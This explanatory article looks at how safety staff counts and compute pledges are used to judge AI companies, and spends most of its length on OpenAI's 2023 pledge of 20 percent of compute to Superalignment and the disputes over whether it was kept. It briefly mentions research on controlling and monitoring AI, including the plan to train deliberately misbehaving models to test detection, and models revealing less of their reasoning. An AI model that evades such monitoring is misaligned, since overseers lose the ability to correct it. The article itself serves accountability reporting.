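# Safety Team Headcounts and Compute Pledges as Measures of AI Companies' Commitment to Safety

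## Why reporters count safety staff and computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That is the best-known figure for an AI company's commitment to safety. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to lead the research, and closed it ten months later. Reporters, officials and campaigners have continued to judge AI companies by similar figures. They count the people who work on safety, note who has left, and ask how much computing power those who remain can use.

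A staff count or computing figure can be accurate and still mislead, because companies use the word "safety" for several different jobs and can measure computing power against different totals.

### What compute is and why teams compete for it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Companies use it to produce models from large amounts of data (training), to run experiments, and to run finished models for customers (inference). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips, cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

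Like other AI researchers, safety researchers need compute because they have to try their methods on models to find out whether they work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes an OpenAI team's plan to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at safety research and then run it at a very large scale. The team also planned to train badly behaved models on purpose to check that its methods would catch them.

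A chip running one of these experiments can't serve customers or train the next product at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of this tradeoff, in which a company divides its chips among safety research, customers and capabilities research (research meant to make AI systems able to do more). Giving more compute to safety means either cutting services to customers now or getting better models later. In the model, which option does less harm depends on how much customers stand to gain from the finished technology.

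Companies allocate compute through budgets. Fortune (2024) reported that teams at OpenAI had quarterly allowances and put in "flex" requests when they wanted more. Someone who distrusts a company's statements can reasonably look at its compute, because a chief executive can call safety the top priority without giving anything up, but giving chips to the safety team leaves fewer for other teams that want them.

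Compute is usually counted in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip), so a thousand chips running for a day come to 24,000 GPU-hours. But chips differ in speed, and a large company owns many kinds. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reporting of compute, would have companies convert everything into one unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and publish the conversion rates. If a company rates a newer chip at three H100s, then an hour on the newer chip counts as three. A safety team that mostly gets older chips will have a larger share of the company's compute in raw GPU-hours than in converted ones.

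Dean and Larsen also give an invented example of a company's compute report. Serving customers takes 21 percent of the company's compute, including 2 percent whose results feed back into training. Capabilities research takes 64 percent and other research 4 percent. Another 4 percent goes to safeguard classifiers, which are models that check requests or outputs for misuse while a product is running, and 7 percent sits idle. If all of the other research were safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety research uses 4 percent of all its compute or nearly 6 percent of its research compute. A compute share, meaning safety compute divided by some total, is hard to interpret without knowing which total the company used.

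### The jobs that go by the name of safety

The Superalignment team did long-term alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that nobody has built yet. OpenAI said this was in addition to its existing work on current models and on problems such as misuse and disinformation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment team and a separate Interpretability team that studies how language models work internally.

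Testing for dangerous capabilities is a separate job, in which staff check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the full extent of what they can do, and OpenAI's Preparedness team has assessed catastrophic risks. This work produces knowledge about a model, which doesn't by itself make the model safer but may persuade managers to delay a release or add protections.

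Product safeguards staff handle those protections by building classifiers, investigating suspicious accounts and writing usage rules. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for roles of this kind, including an analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Safeguards can also use a lot of compute, because the checking continues for as long as the models run. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI put the additional compute for its new monitoring at about 20 percent. This figure is different from the 20 percent of 2023, which was compute for research on a future problem.

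Content moderators review what users post on a platform and remove what breaks the rules. This work is older than AI safety work and employs far more people. It is mainly a job at social media companies, but some of those companies now also build AI models, and their "safety" figures may combine moderation with AI safety work.

Some teams fit none of these descriptions well. The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* profiled Anthropic's societal impacts team in December 2025, when its nine members studied the broader effects of AI on people and left direct harms such as scams and bioweapons to others. Reporters could reasonably disagree about whether to count those nine as safety staff, depending on how they define the term.

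### Inputs, results and what a reporter can find out

The press reports four kinds of numbers about safety work. The first is safety headcount, the number of staff whom a company, a reporter or another outsider counts as working on safety. The second is hires and departures, often of a single well-known person. The third is compute pledges, public promises to give a stated amount or share of compute to safety work. The fourth is the measured share of compute used for safety. At least one such figure has been available since September 2026, Anthropic's estimate that it used roughly 6 percent of its research compute for safety during a week in July.

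All four are input measures, which means they describe what a company puts into an activity rather than what the activity achieves. A fire department's budget is an input, and the number of people who die in fires is a result. For an AI company, a result might be the rate at which a model helps with harmful requests, or the number of harmful images it has produced. Published research falls somewhere in between. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of each company's publications that concern safety by having an AI model classify their titles. Unlike a headcount, this measures finished work, but a company can publish many papers without making its products safer.

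Most people would rather know the results of safety work than the inputs to it. Reporters use inputs such as staff and computing power partly because they can be stated briefly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports its whole finding in the headline. Inputs also look easy to compare. Anyone can see that thirty people are more than three, but comparing the quality of two companies' alignment research takes an expert, and experts may not agree.

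The more serious reason is that outsiders have great difficulty judging the work itself. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes systems of thousands of partly independent AI agents, so complex that reviewing them in real time will be extremely difficult. Models have also begun to show less of how they arrive at their answers. Independent evaluators might be able to judge the work instead, but Mills reports that some people distrust them because of their ties to the industry. A reporter can't settle any of this before a deadline, but can telephone two former employees and ask how many people were on the team. Departures are even easier to report, since each has a name and a date, and sometimes a public statement of the reasons.

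There are also good reasons to measure inputs. When Anthropic published its own figures, it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical objects whose electricity use and logs an auditor can check. When long-term alignment research aims to control systems that don't exist yet, nobody can count its successes today, so effort is nearly all there is to measure.

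### Facebook's 40,000 people

Technology reporters had covered similar headcounts at Facebook. In July 2018, a Facebook vice president wrote in *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* (Silver, 2018) that the company's "safety and security" teams were doubling to 20,000 that year, including 7,500 content reviewers. A December update to the post raised the total to over 30,000, about half of them reviewers, so reviewers account for about three quarters of the difference between the two totals. The reviewers were a mix of full-time employees, contractors and people at partner companies. Facebook (2018) gave the same breakdown that December in a reply to a newspaper story, and noted that the paper had added it to the article.

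Facebook's count of safety and security staff kept rising, to over 35,000 in October 2019 and 40,000 in September 2021. In *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, Wagner (2021) called the 40,000 "employees" but then reported a spokesman's explanation that the figure included outside contractors who focused on content moderation. Four months later the company, by then renamed Meta, said its partner companies had over 15,000 reviewers (Meta, 2022). If the 40,000 included all of those reviewers, more than a third of Facebook's safety and security staff worked for other companies.

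None of this makes the number false. Facebook gave it consistently and explained what it covered, though readers had to read further to find the explanation. But every version comes from the company, and the reporters who repeated it didn't make their own count. The phrase "safety and security" also grouped thousands of people who reviewed posts with the engineers who built the tools.

In 2021 Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security, up from 10,000 five years earlier. According to Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021), the company gave out the figure days after a newspaper had reported that it had failed to fix harms that researchers had identified. The complaint was about results, and the number of staff didn't show whether the harms had been fixed. If anything, a company with so many people on the problem had less excuse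 for leaving it unsolved. Meta has since used the figure on a page about its safety work, which says the teams have "more than quadrupled" since 2016.

### The same habit in coverage of AI

The figures for AI companies are much smaller, and they come from critics and former staff at least as often as from the companies. In February 2026 a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported that xAI's AI safety team had consisted of "just two or three people" for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The xAI figure comes from two unnamed sources, and the company did not respond to the reporters' questions. Other outlets soon repeated the figure, and Orain (2026), a Basque news site, included the comparison with OpenAI without saying what period the figure covered or what the team did.

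The main subject of the investigation was a wave of sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI may well have had too few people to prevent this, but the headcount doesn't establish that, because the reporters describe the tiny team as responsible for preventing major harms such as users building cyberweapons. Safety staff at X, the social network where many of the images spread, had repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. These warnings are better evidence about xAI's priorities than the headcount, because they indicate that managers knew of the danger and went ahead.

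Reporters also treat departures as a sign of a company's commitment to safety. In *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) covered two watchdog groups' doubts about OpenAI's commitment to safety, and recalled that Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, left with a public complaint that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". When OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) presented the news as the latest in a long series of departures and team closures. The next month, in *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. OpenAI denied this, but both sides agreed that senior staff in other teams were now in charge of areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared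 to have lost a job, so a headcount might not have changed.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety concerns, was among the protesters outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. The early team is decent evidence of what the founders cared about in 2021, but most of Anthropic's more than 5,000 current employees joined later.

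## Working out what a pledge promises: OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and stated its compute pledge twice in the announcement, in different words. In the summary at the top, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that the same 20 percent would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI didn't give the amount in chips or GPU-hours, or explain how it would count it. Readers have to work out the amount from a few phrases, most of which have more than one sensible reading.

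### "20% of the compute we've secured to date"

The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, so compute it bought later doesn't count. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI's own spending on compute was still climbing steeply in 2026. A fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023 is therefore probably a small part of what it has now.

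Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI launches Superalignment taskforce*, pointed out this limit soon after the announcement and still called the amount "far in excess of anyone's expectations". The two judgments are compatible, because the same amount of compute can be huge for a small research field and minor for the company that supplies it. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, argued in an interview that summer with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people should compare the pledge with other spending on alignment and not with OpenAI's spending on capabilities. A listener had asked Wiblin to press Leike on the comparison with capabilities, but Leike didn't provide it.

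"Secured" is vaguer than "to date". It could cover only the chips that OpenAI could use that day, or it could include chips that the company had ordered but not yet received. In the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the phrase covered everything OpenAI had access to plus everything in its purchase orders. He gave Wiblin the same explanation. Including the orders makes the promise bigger, perhaps much bigger, but also harder to check, since an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had on order on one day in July 2023. OpenAI also didn't say whether the total would change if suppliers delivered late or the company changed its orders. Because Leike was a research leader speaking on podcasts, his explanation is good evidence of what he understood, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the executives who control OpenAI's chips had agreed to.

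It is also unclear whether OpenAI meant to give the researchers one chip in five for four years or a fixed number of GPU-hours to use up. A chip that runs all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours, so nobody can convert "20% of the compute" into hours without knowing how long the chips are supposed to run. By 2027, the 2023 chips will also be rather old, and an hour on one of them will be worth less than an hour on a new one.

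Even "dedicating" compute can mean either setting it aside for a purpose or using it for that purpose. Leike told Filan that the researchers didn't know how much they would need. It might be much less than the 20 percent, or it might be more, and then they would have to ask for it. He seems to have thought of the figure as a budget to draw on. If the researchers had used half of it and wanted no more, he could fairly have said the promise was kept, while a reader who expected them to use the full 20 percent would have called it half broken.

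Filan also asked why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike replied that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show it was serious, but that a much larger one could make people doubt whether the company could still train leading models. So OpenAI chose the number partly for the impression it would make. This means nobody had worked out that superintelligence alignment needed this much compute, though the pledge could still be sincere. When Filan asked whether the share would stay at roughly 20 percent as OpenAI acquired more chips, Leike said that depended on how things went.

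### "Over the next four years"

The four years from the announcement end in July 2027, and Leike gave the team's deadline as mid-2027. As of December 2026, seven months remain.

The four years mean different things in OpenAI's two versions of the promise. In the summary, they are the time in which OpenAI hoped to solve the research problem, and the compute has no end date. In the longer version, they are the period over which OpenAI would dedicate the compute. The word order of the longer version, "secured to date over the next four years," is also easy to misread as a promise about compute that OpenAI had yet to secure. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post was "pretty sure" that OpenAI meant a fifth of all the compute it would have over the period, though the words "to date" make that reading hard to defend.

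The phrase doesn't specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, quotes an insider who said the team was never told whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for a total of 20, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth.

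The last of these suits the team's plan to automate alignment research, though it may look like an excuse for delay. Leike told Filan that after two years the team would want to know which techniques to use, and after three it would want the automated researcher to be mostly done. Only then would the team have something to spend enormous amounts of compute on. He also told Wiblin that no existing method was ready to run at scale. But the team had to run experiments to find those techniques, so it needed some compute from the first year. A sensible schedule would probably have increased the compute over time without starting near zero.

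### Who was to receive the compute

In the summary, OpenAI promised the compute to "this effort" in the sentence that introduced the new team, so a reader could easily conclude that the team would get all of it. In the longer version, OpenAI promised the compute to work on the problem. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, including some that would scale up methods and deploy them.

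Leike's comments support the broader reading. He first described the commitment to Filan as compute for "this effort", then added "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". When Wiblin suggested that a new team with a fifth of OpenAI's compute must have an extremely high amount per person, Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". His team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling might then use most of the chips. Leike's team had about 20 people at the time, and he doubted it would pass a hundred within the four years.

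If the compute belongs to a problem, someone has to decide which work counts toward solving it. OpenAI drew one boundary clearly by keeping its existing safety work separate from the new team's. This exclusion matters because OpenAI could otherwise have met some of the pledge with compute it was using anyway. Leike told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's current models had spread across many teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, or even hundreds.

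The boundary with capabilities research is much less clear. Leike divided the automated researcher's future tasks into ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, which people also do to make models more capable, and problems specific to alignment. He expected the field in general to automate the first group and saw his team's job as speeding up the second. But a single model would have to do both, so the compute that trained it would serve both purposes. Mowshowitz worried that the whole plan might be "capabilities in disguise", whether or not anybody intended it. If OpenAI trained a model that was good at research of every kind and then used it for alignment one day in ten, the company could count all of the training compute toward the pledge, or a tenth of it, or none.

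### How the promise changed in retelling

Most people learned of the pledge secondhand, and the limits in OpenAI's wording were often lost. The phrase "to date" was dropped most often. The South China Morning Post's headline described a mission to prevent AI from "going rogue" that would eat up "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power", which most readers would take to mean a fifth of everything the company runs. The Reuters story underneath was closer but still misleading. It put the promise at 20 percent of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which, without "to date", looks like a share of all the company's growth until 2027. Kahn's investigation of the pledge has the accurate phrase "then-available computing resources" in the text but the looser "20% of its computing power" in the headline.

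Other writers changed the recipient as well. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its AI Safety Newsletter that OpenAI had a new team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". It compared this with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI companies put about half of their resources into safety research. The comparison makes sense only if OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of its resources in general, which it wasn't. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, also wrote that the company was dedicating a fifth of its compute resources to the team. Wiblin introduced the interview with Leike by telling listeners that OpenAI would give "over 20%" of its computational resources to the project, although Leike explained in the interview that the figure applied to compute secured so far.

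Lack of space doesn't explain these changes. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* described the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's "currently secured compute power", and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* wrote of "today's secured computing power". Each kept the most important limit with one extra word, though neither said that the four-year period applied to the compute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* kept both the limit and the period, but it misdescribed what the compute was for. It said the team's work would revolve around making current models safer and reducing problems such as misuse and bias, which OpenAI had assigned to other people.

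The looser version had reached Congress by July 2024, when five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking whether the company still planned to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They cited the original announcement in a footnote, but their question left out both the 2023 limit and the restriction to superintelligence. OpenAI could therefore answer about either the promise it had made or the one the senators described.

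Altman answered publicly ten days later and changed the promise again. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduced his post, in which he said OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He added that OpenAI had said so the previous July, which was not quite accurate. The 2023 announcement had promised compute for superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include work on current models. Altman also left out the date that fixed the total. The new words "at least" made the promise firmer in one respect, but the other changes loosened it.

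Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI after it seemingly took a backseat* misreported "at least" 20 percent as "up to 20%". This turned a minimum into a maximum, which OpenAI could meet by giving nothing. NDTV reported that OpenAI's written reply to the senators promised "20% of its computing resources" over multiple years, although OpenAI had limited the figure in the letter to resources it had already secured.

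### What the readings are worth in an invented example

OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to calculate the pledge in real units, but invented ones can show how much the readings differ. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplies 100 units a year, and the company's total compute doubles every year. OpenAI then has 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 over the four years.

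| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| Five units a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 1.3% |

Someone who read the South China Morning Post's headline would expect 300 units. OpenAI's wording better supports 80 units, which assumes that the company sets aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and leaves them with the researchers for the whole period. To get 20 units, one has to read the pledge as a fifth of a single year's supply, spread over four years. That is a narrow reading, but the announcement doesn't rule it out. The highest figure is fifteen times the lowest.

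A reporter's impression would also depend on when they asked. Under the 80-unit reading, the company gives the pledge the same amount of compute each year, but that amount is 20 percent of its total in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth. Both figures would be accurate, but a story comparing them would seem to show a company abandoning its promise.

Counting purchase orders changes the result again. Suppose that chips already on order in July 2023 supply another 50 units a year from the second year on. The fixed total then rises to 150 units a year, and a fifth of it is 30. The researchers get 110 units over the four years instead of 80.

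The last two rows of the table are the hardest cases for anyone trying to hold a company to its word. Someone with access to the company's records could see that it was using 1 or 2 units a year instead of 5, but that wouldn't prove a breach, because the company never said which schedule it was following. After three years it has delivered 5 units. Its record up to then would be the same whether it was on course to deliver the other 15 or had forgotten about the pledge, and only the fourth year can show which is true.

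Catching up also takes a smaller share of the company's compute the longer it waits. The missing 15 units are less than 2 percent of the 800 it has in the last year. Even a company that had given nothing for three years could deliver the full 80 units in the fourth with a tenth of that year's compute. OpenAI's real growth has surely been less regular, but growth on this scale makes it much easier to deliver compute late than early. Researchers who had waited three years for the chips might not feel they had received what they were promised.

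### What a checkable pledge would state

A company could have avoided nearly all of this uncertainty by stating which chips count towards the total, on what date, and whether orders are included. Stating a total takes some care, as OpenAI's unrelated 20 percent figure of August 2026, for its new monitoring, shows. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's full phrase, "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". That phrase states the total properly, but OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its compute it was monitoring, so outsiders couldn't work out what share of all its compute the monitoring used. If the company monitored a tenth of its compute, for example, the monitoring would use about 2 percent.

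The pledge would also need a unit, such as the H100-hours that Dean and Larsen suggest. The company should specify whether it is promising to set the compute aside or to use it. The compute could go to one team or to any team working on a stated problem, as long as the company specifies which. The company would also have to decide in advance how its definition of safety work applies to hard cases, especially models that are useful for both safety and capabilities research.

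The schedule is the term a company has the best reason to resist. Leike told Filan that his team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the compute wisely, and a rigid quota could push researchers to run wasteful experiments to meet it. A low yearly minimum, with a larger total for the whole period, would allow a plan that needs most of its compute late. It would also let outsiders notice within a year if the researchers were getting almost no compute.

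Finally, someone has to report the figures. Leike accepted that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its four-year research goal. In its announcement, OpenAI made no similar commitment about the compute, and promised only to share more about its research plans. In the same interview, Leike argued that audits of AI systems have to be independent of the company that builds them, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. His argument applies at least as well to audits of a company's promises.

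A hypothetical version of the 2023 pledge using these terms might run as follows. The company will count all the chips it can use or has on order on July 5, 2023, and convert their yearly capacity into H100-hours. It will make at least 5 percent of that capacity available in each of the next four years, and at least 20 percent of the four-year total overall, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Any team may use the compute, but work on current products doesn't count, and a model trained for several purposes counts only in proportion to its use for this research. Every July, an outside auditor will publish how many hours were offered and how many were used. Under this version, anyone could have read the auditor's first report by the summer of 2024 and known whether the company had met its minimum for the year.

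## Finding out whether the pledge was kept

OpenAI never published an audit of this kind. By the summer of 2024 it had closed the Superalignment team, and outsiders had to judge the pledge from a resignation statement, anonymous interviews and a letter to the Senate. These sources are fairly strong evidence that the team never received close to a fifth of the compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the company as a whole has devoted to the problem, and it has until July 2027 to deliver the rest.

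### The resignations of May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike. Sutskever's departure became public on May 14, 2024, when Metz reported it in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO* (2024). Leike posted "I resigned" the next day but didn't explain why until May 17, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024).

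Leike's explanation was mostly about OpenAI's priorities. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024) that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about them "for quite some time". He complained only briefly about compute, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

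No one better placed than Leike has spoken under his own name. He ran the team and had explained the pledge to the public a year earlier. But he gave no figure, and a team can struggle for compute even when a company keeps its promise. Leike had said in 2023 that the researchers might need more than the 20 percent. His statement is therefore good evidence that the team had less compute than he thought it needed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken its pledge.

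Sutskever's exit is weaker evidence still. Only Leike complained about compute, though reporters often mention the two resignations together. In his farewell post, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly, AI as capable as a person) that was "both safe and beneficial". In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted by Calcalist, he explained that he had "a big new vision" that seemed to him better suited to a new company.

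OpenAI closed the team at once. Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, the company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs. OpenAI described this as a reorganisation that would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, and said the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before either leader announced that he was leaving.

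Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) relayed a report that John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, would now lead research on the risks of more powerful models. OpenAI therefore still had someone in charge of the problem for which it had promised the compute. Closing the team didn't cancel the pledge, but it removed the only group that outsiders could ask about it.

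Altman and Brockman answered Leike within a day. Altman wrote that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". In a longer post that both men signed, they called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was building than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. But in 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for work on future systems. Neither Kahn nor Axios reported a reply from either man to the complaint about compute.

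### What six people told Fortune

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn published the most detailed account of the team's compute so far. It draws on interviews with half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its "flex" requests for more.

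The sources said that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

This is good evidence about the team's share. Six people agreed on the main point, and they described a process and named executives, which gave OpenAI something specific to deny. Their account also fits what Leike had just said in public. But readers can't tell whether all six worked on the team or had compared notes beforehand, and people who have just watched a team close may well be angry. Kahn had no figure for the share, so "far less" than 20 percent could mean 10 percent or 1 percent.

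The refused requests are the most useful detail because they show that the researchers kept asking for more compute while they were still far below 20 percent, and that OpenAI chose to use it elsewhere. Without those requests, the low share in the first year could have simply reflected the team's plan, which called for most of its compute late, once it had methods worth running at scale. OpenAI may still have intended to make up the difference later.

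The insider who said the team was never given a schedule also told Kahn that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. This weakens any claim that OpenAI broke the promise, since nobody can show that a quarterly budget falls short of an undefined amount. It also reflects badly on OpenAI, because a company that means to hand over a fifth of its chips has to budget for that at some point, and ten months after the announcement the people who expected to use them had seen no plan.

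Kahn's six sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Altman, then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the firing, lost his seat and never came back to work. Five of the sources said the problems got worse after this, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. The sixth said the problems had been there from the beginning.

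If the five sources are right, OpenAI may have made the pledge sincerely and then let it lapse when the team's protector fell out with the chief executive. Even so, a four-year promise should not have depended on that relationship. If the sixth source is right, OpenAI never allocated the compute it had pledged. Both accounts could be partly true if the team was short of chips in the summer and the shortage had worsened by the winter. The disagreement also makes it a little more likely that the sources were speaking from memory rather than repeating an agreed story.

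In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people trying to control AI systems smarter than they are. The paper shows that the team had some compute, but not how much. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Outsiders can't check this, because there are no published results from experiments the team never ran.

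### How exit agreements limited who could speak

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or both. Vested equity was often the vast majority of an OpenAI employee's total pay, according to a later article, *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*.

OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Kahn reported that the terms let OpenAI take back the equity of anyone who criticised it in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign would also lose their equity. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019. They became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign and gave the details to a Vox reporter.

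Altman said he hadn't known about the provision on equity and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Kahn's report appeared on May 21, 2024, he was still describing the new paperwork as under way. OpenAI later wrote to senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, noted in a letter that OpenAI said it had told these employees so in May and followed up in July.

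The six sources' anonymity should reduce a reader's trust in them only slightly, because they had an obvious reason to hide their names that was unrelated to whether they were telling the truth. The clause also explains why so few people complained openly while the team existed, so the lack of open complaints isn't evidence that the compute arrived.

However, the terms restricted criticism but not praise, so a former member of the team who thought OpenAI was keeping its promise could have said so under their own name without risking any equity. Nobody appears to have done so, which counts slightly against OpenAI. It would count for more if employees had been free to discuss the company's compute, but they were also under nondisclosure agreements, which can cover favourable confidential information as well as damaging information. Grassley, a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI in August 2024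 that its agreements might be keeping employees from reporting problems to government regulators.

Some former staff spoke under their own names after OpenAI dropped the clause. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that September, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, said he resigned because he had "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. That is a judgment about OpenAI's leaders, and readers can't use it to estimate how many chips the safety researchers had.

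### OpenAI's answer to five senators

The senators who wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024 cited Kahn's report in a footnote. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), they asked whether OpenAI planned to honor the pledge. If so, they asked what steps it had taken or would take, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to AI safety research.

This was the most direct official attempt to get the percentage, but the senators asked for it only if OpenAI said it would not keep the promise. OpenAI could therefore say yes and omit the percentage without refusing to answer any question. The senators would have done better to ask for the percentage in either case, along with the 2023 total.

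Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company continued to uphold its commitment (NDTV, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He said the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team alone. He didn't say what percentage of the compute had gone to safety so far.

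Kwon's letter is the best evidence of what OpenAI considers itself bound to do, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI has done, because it omits the current share of compute, which he could have stated in one line. His position on the team was fairly well supported, since the announcement and Leike's interviews had both allowed for other teams. But he widened the pledge's purpose to AI safety in general, as Altman did in his post the next day, and replaced the four years with a "multi-year period", which has no end date.

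Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety promises, at first accused OpenAI of gaslighting. He pointed out that the company had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence. As far as he knew, everyone had taken the compute to be for Superalignment, including people at or close to OpenAI. He also thought Kwon's description of the total was close to the most misleading possible way of saying that the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023 and that OpenAI could wait until 2027 to use it.

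Stein-Perlman later corrected himself on the first point. He wrote that the longer passage in OpenAI's announcement had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team, though he thought the promise still didn't cover work on near-term safety. He stood by the rest of his criticism, arguing that even if OpenAI had no literal duty to provide any compute before 2027, it had violated the spirit of the promise by denying the team both the compute and a plan for when to provide it.

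The corrected version is the fairest reading of the announcement that either side has offered. Stein-Perlman dropped a popular accusation that the text didn't support and kept the part that Kwon didn't answer in his letter. Stein-Perlman also asserted, without giving evidence, that the team's compute hadn't gone to other safety work instead. This would be important if true, but an outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to check it.

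### The report of 1 to 2 percent

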